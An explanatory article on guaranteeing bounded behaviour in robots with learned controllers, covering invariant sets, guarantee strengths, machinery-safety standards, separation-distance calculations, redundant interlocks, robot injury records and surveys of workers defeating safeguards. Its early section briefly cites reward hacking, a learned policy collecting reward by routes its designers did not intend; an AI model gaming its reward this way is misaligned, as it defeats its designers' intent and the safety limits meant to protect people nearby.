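# Guaranteeing bounded behaviour in machines whose behaviour is learned

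## What a behavioural bound is and what learning changes

A behavioural bound is a limit on what a machine can do, whatever its controller chooses. Examples include a fence around a robot and a motor too weak to exceed a certain speed. Bounds matter most for machines run by a learned controller, also called a policy, which is a trained model that chooses the machine's actions from its inputs. Nobody writes out such a machine's behaviour step by step, but the people who work near it need to know what it cannot do. Most of the methods come from two older disciplines, machinery safety and control theory. Machinery safety is the engineering practice of protecting people from machines, backed by law and international standards. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by measuring and correcting it.

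### One arm, programmed and then trained

A robot arm lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. At first, an engineer programs it line by line: go to this point above the conveyor at this speed, close the gripper, rise 40 centimetres, swing to the pallet, lower, open. The engineer also writes a specification, a precise statement of what the machine must or must not do. Colleagues check the program against it by reading the code and running it on every listed size of box. For critical software they can also use model checking, in which a computer explores every possible execution of a model of the program and either confirms that the specification holds or produces a run that breaks it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as a complete toolkit for building highly dependable software.

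Then the boxes start arriving in mixed sizes and at odd angles, so the company replaces the program with a neural network that turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands. Engineers can train the network on demonstrations by guiding the arm through many picks for it to imitate. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each box placed. With either method, the arm may stack better than before, but the old review no longer works.

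One reason is that examples and rewards make a poor specification. A reward of one point per box does not specify how fast the arm may swing past a person. Manganaris and colleagues list the known consequences: reward hacking, where the policy collects reward by a route its designers did not intend, and overfitting, where it copies the demonstrations too closely to cope with anything else. They contrast this with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In their example, one short formula captures exactly the rule that a robot in an office building must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. The trained arm comes with no such formula, and an engineer cannot find the rule by reading the network, because none of the numbers that make it up corresponds to "slow down near the gate".

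Testing cannot cover every input the arm might receive. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different values, and the arm sees a stream of larger images. Testers can search for inputs on which the arm breaks a rule, a method called falsification. This finds faults, but a search that finds none proves nothing about the inputs it missed. Good results also do not automatically carry over to new conditions, such as a new gripper or different lighting. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, warns that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

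Retraining also makes changes harder to review. When a programmer edits one line, a reviewer can compare the two versions and concentrate on what the edit affects. Retraining can change every number in the network, which can alter how the arm handles boxes unrelated to the new data. Gao and colleagues therefore hold that each new set of trained parameters needs validation before release. The change may even come from somebody else's machine. *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a laser cutter that uses 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups to push finished parts out of a metal sheet. When a part sticks, the machine tries another way, and the manufacturer can pass what worked to every other machine of the type.

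### A limit that holds whatever the controller chooses

ISO nonetheless classes that laser cutter as an example without safety implications. Guards, physical barriers that separate people from a hazard, restrict access to the cutting table, so nobody needs to know how the pins will move next. ISO gives the same classification to a packaging robot, similar to the box-moving arm, that learns to fit pieces of random size onto a pallet.

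A bound limits the machine's states, actions, energy or the space it occupies. It is useful because the argument for it holds for any sequence of choices the controller might make. For the arm, a bound on states might keep the gripper inside the cell, and a bound on actions might cap the torque of each motor. A bound on energy might limit moving mass and speed together, since 10 kilograms carry 20 joules at 2 metres per second and 5 joules at 1 metre per second. Control engineers write each limit as an inequality. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses the form c(x, u, w) ≤ 0, where x is the machine's state, u the command and w any disturbance. For a speed limit of 1 metre per second, c is the speed minus 1.

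A bound requires much less than a full specification. A robot arm that never violates its bound can still drop every box. The engineer gives up any promise about the quality of the work in exchange for a claim that other people can check. Bounds usually reduce performance too, because a slower arm moves fewer boxes and a fenced one cannot hand them to a worker.

ISO's report also describes a case in which learning brings new or greater risks. A driverless factory truck (an automated guided vehicle) that optimises its own routes in an unfenced space may drive faster, accelerate harder, turn suddenly or use passages without enough clearance. ISO suggests sensors that detect bystanders and slow or stop the truck, and a speed low enough that contact does no harm. It concludes that established risk assessment can deal completely with the risks of machine learning. That conclusion depends a good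 deal on the report's scope, which excludes machines designed to act beyond specified limits and learning inside the safety sensors themselves. The report therefore covers only machines whose maker can state the limits and enforce them by some means other than the learned part.

A machine can be within its limits and already be unable to stay there. Suppose the arm rides on a rail, must never pass the 2-metre mark, and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It is at 1.9 metres, moving towards the mark at 2 metres per second. Stopping from speed v with braking a takes a distance of v²/(2a), here 0.4 metres, so even at full braking the arm will stop at 2.3 metres. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its account of safety on invariant sets. An invariant set is a set of states in which some available command always keeps the machine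 inside the set. If the set lies within the limits, a machine that starts in it need never break them.

For the rail, with x as the position and v as the speed towards the mark, the set consists of all states where

x + v²/2a ≤ 2.

Under full braking the left-hand side stays constant, because the distance covered exactly offsets the fall in v²/2a. An arm that starts inside the set can therefore always stay there. A designer can also use the inequality to find the highest speed allowed at each position, which is 1 metre per second at 1.9 metres.

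The bound depends on the arm braking at 5 metres per second squared. If a heavy box halves that rate, an arm that passes 1.9 metres at 1 metre per second stops at 2.1 metres, beyond the limit, even though it obeyed the rule. Brunke and colleagues give the mass distribution of a carried load as an example of what robot designers often don't know. In their view, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that the designer has built into the problem.

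### Three strengths of guarantee

Brunke and colleagues rank guarantees by strength. The strongest is a worst-case guarantee, which means that c ≤ 0 at every time step in every case within the stated assumptions. For the rail, the guarantee might be that the arm never passes 2 metres, provided that it brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more and the position sensor is accurate.

A probabilistic guarantee requires only that c ≤ 0 hold with a stated probability p. The period to which p applies matters as much as the size of p. Brunke and colleagues write the condition for each time step separately, and small chances of violation add up over many steps. If an arm respects its limit with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37 per cent of the time. At ten commands a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

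The weakest form is a guarantee on average. The designer assigns a cost to violations and requires that the expected total stay below a budget d. Researchers in reinforcement learning often work this way, since an average is something that training can push down. The trouble is what an average can hide. Let the limit on contact force be 100 newtons, let the cost be the number of newtons above that limit, and let the budget be an average of 1 newton per pick. Consider two arms over 1,000 picks:

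| | Ordinary picks | Worst pick | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 1,000 picks at 101 N | 101 N | 1 N |
| Arm B | 999 picks at or below 100 N | 1,100 N | 1 N |

Both arms meet the budget exactly. Arm A presses slightly harder than permitted all day, while arm B stays within the limit until it strikes someone with eleven times the permitted force. Counting violations instead of measuring their force would not fix this, because slight and severe violations would then count the same.

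An average limit does restrict how often large excesses can occur. If the excess cannot be negative, Markov's inequality caps the share of picks with an excess of C or more at d/C. An average of 1 newton therefore allows an excess of 1,000 newtons on at most one pick in 1,000, which is exactly arm B's rate. But the average also covers different starting positions. If arm B's bad pick happens whenever a box arrives in one rare orientation, the limit does not protect a worker standing there at that moment. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) objects that meeting a limit on expected cost gives no probability of safety from a particular starting state. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts a limit on the number of times a mobile robot crashes per trajectory with one that forbids it from ever crashing into a pedestrian.

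Average limits remain in use because worst-case limits require an accurate model of the machine and make it cautious. Schoellig and colleagues note that under uncertainty strict limits may be excessively conservative or impossible to satisfy. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves them for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision or an aircraft exceeding its attitude limits. Softer limits are enough for practice in simulation, for preferences, and for recoverable slips, such as slightly overshooting a speed. Many machines use both kinds. Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on commands are typically hard, while limits on states may be soft.

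The ranking applies when the assumptions are true. A worst-case guarantee that relies on a braking figure nobody has measured may be less useful in practice than a failure probability estimated from years of records.

### Protective measures and safety functions

Machinery safety starts with the hazard, then moves to the controller. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union machinery law that applies from January 2027, defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". A moving arm is a hazard, and so is a box held above head height. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity.

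Manufacturers must reduce risk in a fixed order. They first eliminate the hazard or, where that is impossible, minimise the risk through the design. They then take protective measures, such as guards, against the remaining risk. Last, they inform users of any risk that is left and specify any training or protective equipment. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, a university course text, explains that the international standard ISO 12100 ranks measures in the same order, by effectiveness. For the arm, the designer would first ask whether a lighter arm with weaker motors could do the job, then fence it, and only then put up a sign. This order suits learned controllers because a weak motor limits every policy that could be trained, and a fence works as long as it stands and its gate stays shut. A sign relies on people to anticipate the arm's movements, which learning makes harder.

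Many protective measures depend on equipment acting at the right moment. A safety function is a function whose failure would increase the risk of harm. The usual example is a gate with an interlock, a device that prevents hazardous operation unless a condition holds. When the gate opens, the interlock stops the arm. Lundteigen stresses that the function includes everything from the sensor on the gate, through the logic, to the parts that cut power and apply the brakes. It can share hardware with the machine's ordinary control system, but the builder must then demonstrate that ordinary functions cannot block or delay it, even when they are faulty. When the ordinary control system includes a neural network, safety depends heavily on this separation.

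A designer has to describe each safety function in detail. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German Social Accident Insurance to the main standard for safety-related machine controls, lists what belongs in the description. The list includes the event that triggers the function, the required reaction, the permitted response time and the conditions for a restart. The reaction must bring the machine to a safe state, one it can remain in without causing harm. For the arm this is normally standing still, though cutting the power may not be enough, because a suction gripper without power drops its box and an arm without brakes sags. DGUV's list therefore also includes the machine's behaviour when its energy supply fails. Some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot reach a safe state simply by stopping.

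The standard grades the reliability of safety functions, such as the gate stopping the arm, by performance level (PL), from a to e, according to the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents the safety function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. The bands below follow Lundteigen, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

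| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These are rates for one safety function on one machine. A thousand arms with gates at PL d, running day and night, would together have between one and nine dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because someone would also have to open the gate before a technician found the fault. The risk assessment determines the required level. IFA (2017), DGUV's research institute for occupational safety, reduces the choice to three questions: whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether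 they could get out of the way.

The failure rate describes hardware that wears out or breaks at random. IFA separates such failures from systematic faults, which are present from the design onwards and include software errors. Designers deal with systematic faults through disciplined development and testing, with stricter measures for higher performance levels. A trained network fits this scheme badly. When it mistakes a sleeve for a box flap, no component has failed, and there may be no faulty line of code. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 standard has no requirements specific to artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, treats AI inside a safety function separately from conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. The conventional arrangement is much easier to defend for the box-moving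 arm, because the performance level then applies to the gate switch, logic and brakes, and the network does not need one. The resulting guarantee holds for every policy, because a stopped arm cannot strike anyone, but it is subject to the failure rate of the equipment that stops the arm when the gate opens.

### Four places to impose a bound

Designers can impose a bound around the machine, between the controller and the motors, inside the trained network, or during training.

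The bound around the machine consists of switches and a steel fence, with the fence far enough out that nobody can reach the arm before it stops. This bound can be designed without knowledge of the network and still holds after any retraining, provided that the arm's reach, speed and load stay within the figures used to design the fence.

A safety filter between the controller and the motors can check each proposed action and change or reject any that would break a limit. Schoellig and colleagues point out that such filters are independent of the policy, so the same filter can be used with the next version of the network. The filter still needs information about where the arm is and how it will respond to a command. If that information comes from the same camera the network uses, one dirty lens can make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

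A bound inside the trained network is a mathematical proof that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. The proof covers one set of trained weights, so retraining the network requires a new proof.

During training, engineers can penalise violations or constrain what the policy learns. This needs no extra hardware and can make violations rarer, but it usually gives the weakest kind of guarantee. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which works without a model of the machine's physics. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* accordingly recommends soft limits while the policy is learning and a hard filter once the machine is running.

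## Guards, interlocks and safe distances in a fenced robot cell

In January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Williams had entered the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a robotic transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes this as the first robot-related death in the country. The robot kept working, and nobody found Williams for 30 minutes.

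A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, the manufacturer, which settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) records Litton's argument that Ford had promised to train its staff and to keep them out of the storage area unless a lock-out system was on. Williams's family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms. The appeal courts decided only that Litton could not recover the money from Ford, so Litton's account of the lock-out remains an allegation.

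This robot ran a program that engineers could read, and none of its behaviour was learned, but this did not protect a man standing in its path with his back turned. Since then, the standard remedy has been to keep people away from robots that are able to move.

### Inside the cell

Today the box-stacking arm would work in a cell built to ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of that standard, covers the whole installation, from guards and stop functions to restarting. The steel fence around the arm has to be high enough and far enough away that nobody can reach the arm over or through it, and strong enough to withstand a box that the gripper releases mid-swing.

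Technicians enter through the interlocked gate. If the arm takes a long time to stop, the designer can add guard locking, a bolt that holds the gate shut until the arm is at rest. Finished pallets leave through an opening in the fence, where a gate would get in the way. A light curtain, a row of light beams with a receiver for each, covers this opening and stops the arm when something interrupts a beam. The safety controls must briefly suspend the curtain's stop function whenever a pallet passes, which is called muting, and the designer must ensure that nobody can walk in alongside the pallet.

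Emergency stop buttons cover dangers that the other measures miss, but they depend on somebody noticing the danger and knowing what to press. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan who climbed over a safety fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. His colleagues did not know the controls and could not stop the arm. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a separate "normal stop" for everyday use, which the consultancy IBF Solutions says is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

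An open gate does not protect a technician well enough during maintenance, because a colleague might close it. The technician therefore switches off the energy supply, locks the switch with a personal padlock and keeps the key. This procedure, called lockout, must also cover stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm.

Closing the gate must not restart the arm. Somebody outside first checks that the cell is empty, presses a reset button and then gives a separate start command. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, requires extra measures against an unexpected restart wherever a whole person can fit inside the safeguarded space. The designer must also place the reset button out of reach of anyone inside the cell.

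A barrier can become part of the hazard. OSHA's *Robotics* summarises a 1984 case in which a robot pinned a maintenance worker between its back end and a steel safety pole. Posch adds that the man had crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal off the floor, three weeks after a one-week course in robotics. The 2025 standard has a clause on preventing people from becoming trapped inside the safeguarded space.

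These measures work regardless of what the controller does. The fence is a physical barrier, and the gate interlock, light curtain and stop button act on the power supply and brakes, downstream of the controller. This independence holds only if the controller cannot release the gate lock, mute the light curtain or reset the cell.

United States law is much less detailed. eCFR's *General requirements for all machines*, a section of the federal workplace rules, requires employers to provide "one or more methods of machine guarding" for the operator and other employees nearby. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces those rules, has no regulations specific to robots, according to *OSHA and Robotics* in the trade publication Robotics 24/7. Its lockout rules do apply to robots, and in 2016 a Nissan plant paid $12,675 over inadequate training in locking out a robot.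 For technical detail, inspectors have OSHA's manual chapter *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, which draws on industry practice and voluntary standards. They can also cite an employer under the General Duty Clause, a catch-all provision on serious recognised hazards. An OSHA presentation lists one such citation after a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

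### Calculating the separation distance

A light curtain protects people only if it is far enough from the arm that the arm stops before they can reach it. ISO 13855 defines the separation distance S as the minimum distance between the point where the safeguard is triggered and the hazard zone, so that the dangerous movement ends before any part of the body arrives.

The calculation starts as a race. Let T be the overall system response time, which runs from the moment the sensor reacts until the arm is safe, and let K be the speed at which a person approaches. In time T the person covers a distance of K × T, so the curtain must be at least that far from the arm. The person may also have a head start, because a hand can pass between two beams before anything interrupts one. The standard calls the length of this head start the reaching distance, D_DS. Finally, sensors measure positions imperfectly,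 and a supplement Z allows for this and similar effects. Together these give

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

For someone walking, K is 1.6 metres per second. If the cell takes 0.5 seconds to sense the person and stop the robot arm, K × T is 0.8 metres. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide to applying the standard to cameras and scanners, explains the other terms. A device that can't reliably detect objects smaller than 70 millimetres can miss a person's arm, so the designer must add 850 millimetres for an outstretched arm. The total distance is then 1.65 metres plus Z.

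A device that detects 55-millimetre objects picks up the upper arm from the elbow onwards. Only the forearm and hand can get through undetected, so the allowance falls to 388 millimetres. The table applies DGUV's method to the 0.5-second cell, where Z is 50 millimetres for position error plus the size of the smallest detectable object.

| Smallest object reliably detected | K × T | Reaching distance | Z | Separation distance |
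|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 800 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 1,293 mm |
| 70 mm | 800 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,770 mm |
| 200 mm | 800 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,900 mm |

Hands move faster than people walk, and *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the approach speed K as 2 metres per second for the upper limbs. If the calculated distance is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate it using the walking speed, but the result must be at least 500 millimetres. Older documents write the formula as S = (K × T) + C, with a single allowance C for intrusion. Both versions will remain in use for a while because the 2025 robot standard still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855.

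A learned controller makes the stopping time T harder to determine, because T depends on the arm's speed, load and reach. Pilz notes that an engineer who measures T takes the highest of ten measurements. For a programmed arm, the engineer can take them at the worst point of a known path. A trained policy may later combine speed, load and reach in a way the measurements didn't cover, so the engineer has to force the worst combination the hardware permits, or cap the speed by means separate from the policy. If worn brakes raise T from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, a walking person covers another 32 centimetres before the arm stops.

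The evidence for the formula's assumptions about people is decent but narrow. ISO calls its approach speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience". DGUV tested them with 20 people who each worked beside a virtual robot for 40 cycles, and the results supported both the walking and the hand speed. In another DGUV test, 41 of 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over crawled under a detection zone that began 300 millimetres above the floor, a height that the 2010 edition allowed. Only one got under at 200 millimetres, which is now the normal limit, though a risk assessment can still justify 300.

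ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, children under 14, or objects that the machine throws. The last exclusion matters if a policy might release a box at speed, because a strong enough fence will stop the box but a light curtain will not, however far away the curtain is.

### Two channels and self-testing

The distance calculation assumes that the gate switch, the safety logic and the brakes work. Together they form a safety function, and designers raise its performance level mainly by duplicating the equipment and making it test itself. A simplified calculation shows how much each measure contributes.

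Suppose the gate has a single channel (one switch, one logic circuit and one device that cuts the power) that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or PL b. If a second, independent channel can also stop the arm on its own, the stop fails only when both channels have failed. After 20 years without inspection, the chance that a given channel has failed is 1 − e^(−20/30), or about 49 per cent, and the chance that both have is about 24 per cent. Averaged over the 20 years, this is roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or PL c.

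Doubling the hardware gains only one level because the first fault can go unnoticed for years while the arm seems to work normally. Self-testing is meant to find that fault. The safety controls compare the two gate switches each time the gate moves, send short test pulses along the wires to detect short circuits, and check that each power contactor has opened. If any check fails, the arm stays stopped until someone repairs the fault. If the tests catch 99 per cent of dangerous faults, the chance that both channels have undetected faults after 20 years drops to about 0.004 per cent.

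Common-cause failure then dominates. For example, two identical switches on the same bent bracket might both miss the gate opening. If 2 per cent of dangerous faults have a common cause, their rate is 0.02 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | b |
| Two channels, no testing | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
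| Two channels, tests catch 99 per cent of faults | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

The full method in ISO 13849-1 is more elaborate. Testing is also limited in practice because the controls can compare gate switches only when somebody opens the gate. If the gate stays shut for a year, a fault can go undetected for that long.

### The injury record

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each case. The search found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them, or 83 per cent. In 32 cases the robot struck the person while moving under its own power.

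At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs take a person through the gate, and a separation distance doesn't protect someone already inside. Layne therefore recommends complete power shutdown and lockout for such work, as well as respect for the guarded area.

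*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers non-fatal accidents, using the severe-injury reports that US employers send to OSHA. It identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23, with 27 injuries, mostly to legs and feet. The paper recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. The number of finger amputations explains this recommendation, since a sensor that only recognises a torso or a leg will not react to a hand in the gripper.

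Both counts are probably too low. Layne's search found only records that contained one of the keywords, and the short descriptions in older records often left out details. Maintenance appears in 42 per cent of the cases up to 2004 and in 73 per cent of the later ones, but Layne warns that fuller record-keeping may explain the difference. The 2024 paper recommends more structured and detailed reports.

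Both counts also lack exposure data, such as the number of robots in use or the hours that people spend near them, which is a more basic limitation. The 83 per cent figure does not mean that stationary robots are more dangerous than mobile ones, because factories had far more stationary robots for most of the period. Similarly, the risk of maintenance cannot be calculated from the fact that it accounted for 24 of 41 deaths. Maintenance was about 13 times as deadly per hour as everything else if it made up a tenth of all the hours people spent near robots, but only 1.4 times as deadly if it made up half.

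The same gap makes the trend hard to interpret. There were seven to nine deaths in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may well have fallen, but worldwide installations are a poor substitute for American working hours. The record also provides little evidence about learned controllers, since Layne judged that most cases involved traditional industrial robots.

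### Safeguards that people defeat

Workers can also remove a bound on purpose by defeating a safeguard, which means disabling or bypassing it. For example, they can fix a spare actuator to a gate switch so that the controls register a closed gate. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the first large German study of the practice, which used a questionnaire for about 1,000 safety experts and a detailed examination of about 200 machines. The study estimated that around 37 per cent of protective devices were defeated, some temporarily and some permanently.

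A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 17.2 per cent temporarily for particular tasks and 10 per cent permanently. DGUV regards permanent defeating as especially dangerous because it also endangers people who are unaware of it.

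The two studies' figures of 37 and 27 per cent are not directly comparable, because the older one counts protective devices in metalworking and the newer one counts machines across many industries. In the wood and metal sector alone, the newer estimate is 39.6 per cent. The organisers also recruited respondents at trade fairs and through social media, and asked for estimates without inspecting any machines. Still, 57.3 per cent of respondents believed that defeating protective devices had become less common over ten years, while 18.5 per cent thought it had increased.

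Even as rough estimates, these figures limit how much assurance a performance level gives. The two-channel gate at PL e has about a 1.3 per cent chance of a dangerous hardware failure in 20 years of continuous running. If one machine in ten has a permanently defeated safeguard, people defeating safeguards are a much larger threat to the bound than worn-out switches. The survey covers all kinds of machinery, so the share for robot cells could be higher or lower.

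Respondents named fault clearance most often (63.3 per cent), followed by setting up (52.1 per cent) and repair (51.1 per cent). All three tasks require someone to watch the machine move at close range, which an interlocked gate prevents. Among respondents, 45.4 per cent considered movable guards such as gates to be frequently or permanently defeated, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed guards and 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

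Half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8 per cent of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9 per cent elsewhere. The survey cannot separate the effect of tolerance from that of other differences between firms. Small firms, for example, both tolerate defeating safeguards more and report more of it. One respondent in five had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards during installation or servicing, and a few described machines that arrived with substitute actuators.

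Engineers who study the problem mostly blame the design. Apfeld (2012), in the newsletter *KANBrief*, argues that many machines offer no safe way to set up, adjust or find faults, so people cannot do the job without defeating a safeguard. A robot cell can provide a safe way to do this work through a setup mode, which gives people less reason to tape over the gate switch. The technician enters with a hand-held enabling switch, and the arm moves only slowly and only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or clenching it in fright stops the arm.

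Apfeld concedes that people also defeat safeguards on machines with safe modes, usually because the safeguards restrict the view or slow the work too much. Designers should therefore first remove the incentive, then make the safeguards harder to defeat, for instance with coded switches that accept only their own actuator, and finally program the controls to detect implausible signals, such as a gate that never opens during a week of production. The survey's respondents favoured similar remedies, with 72.4 per cent choosing intelligent safeguards and 66.9 per cent a clear commitment by management. These figures are opinions about what would work, not a comparison of the same machines before and after a redesign.

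The quality of the learned controller affects this part of the bound. If the policy drops boxes behind the conveyor or jams the gripper and can't recover by itself, people have to go through the gate more often and have more reason to defeat the interlock.

### What the fence costs

Posch points out that industrial robots are so expensive that fencing adds little to the total cost. A fence also doesn't limit the arm's performance, because a policy can use full speed and force while the gate is shut.

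The floor space required is a larger drawback, particularly where sensors replace a steel fence. If an arm has a reach of 2 metres and the scanner around it needs the 1,770 millimetres calculated above, the area that people must stay out of grows from about 13 to about 45 square metres. A solid fence can stand much closer, but then nobody can pass anything across it. Every entry also stops production until somebody has checked the cell and restarted it, which gives people a reason to defeat the gate interlock.

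Separation also rules out some kinds of work, such as holding a part steady while someone fastens it. ISO 10218 applies to industrial workplaces with working adults and does not cover household robots, robots that serve the public or the movement of robots on mobile platforms. When an arm shares a workbench with a person, the limit has to apply to the arm's speed, its distance from the person or the force of a contact.

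## Distance and contact limits for a robot arm among people

SARA shield is software from the Technical University of Munich that lets a learned policy command a robot arm beside a person without a fence. It checks each movement before the arm makes it and limits the energy with which the arm can strike each part of the person's body. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software builds on two methods that industry already uses. One stops the arm before anyone can touch it, and the other permits contact too gentle to injure.

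### Stopping before contact

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the arm and the person, and the arm must stop before the two can meet. The calculation resembles the one for placing a light curtain, except that the arm may also be moving towards the person. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, apply the standard formula for the protective separation distance:

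S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is the distance the person covers before the arm stops, S_r is the distance the arm covers before it reacts, and S_s is its braking distance. As with the light curtain, C allows for undetected reach and the two Z terms allow for position error, which now includes the robot's own.

The KUKA arm moved at up to 1 metre per second, took 0.1 seconds to react and needed another 0.43 seconds to brake. In those 0.53 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.85 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before reacting and about 0.22 metres while braking, so together they cover 1.17 metres. Nearly three-quarters of this is the person's movement, so better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to approach.

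A slower arm needs less distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for the highest speed the arm may have towards a person at distance S:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, T the arm's reaction time, a its deceleration, and C now a single margin for sensing errors. The table uses v_h = 1.6 metres per second, T = 0.15 seconds, a = 2.5 metres per second squared and C = 0.25 metres.

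| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s |

The arm must stand still when a person is within 0.49 metres, so it cannot hand anyone a part. A person working at the same bench also stops it repeatedly.

### Permitting only harmless contact

Power and force limiting allows a moving arm to touch a person as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for that part of the body. ISO first published such limits in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated this specification. The separation formula is now binding. The pain limits for 29 body regions are in an annex that is formally only guidance, though the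 main text refers to it.

Designers can convert a limit into a speed. For a blow to the chest, Svarny and colleagues use

v = pA/√(μk),

where p is the pressure limit, A the contact area, k the stiffness of the chest and μ the reduced mass, given by 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot. With 40 kilograms for the person and 12 for the arm, μ is 9.2 kilograms and the limit is 0.50 metres per second. They ran the arm at 0.42. The 2016 specification permitted no moving contact with the head, so they also made the arm stop whenever a head came close. Of the collaborative set-ups they tried, the fastest slowed the arm near a person and stopped it only for the head.

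How badly a robot arm injures someone depends heavily on whether the person can move away. In free contact, the arm pushes a hand aside and passes on only part of its energy. In clamping, the hand is trapped against a table or between two parts of the robot, so it absorbs the full impact and stays pinned. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which serious skin injuries from free contact began at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that caused them in clamping. A controller that cannot distinguish the two has to apply the clamping limit even when the arm is moving through open air.

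Thumm and colleagues express the limits as energies. These are their figures for the hand:

| Shape that touches the hand | Limit when clamped | Limit in free contact |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |

The limits allow a wedge to strike a free hand four times as hard as a blunt surface, probably because the two sets of limits are based on different harms. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard and mark the onset of pain, while the sharp ones come from experiments on skin damage, so a blow within the sharp limits may still hurt.

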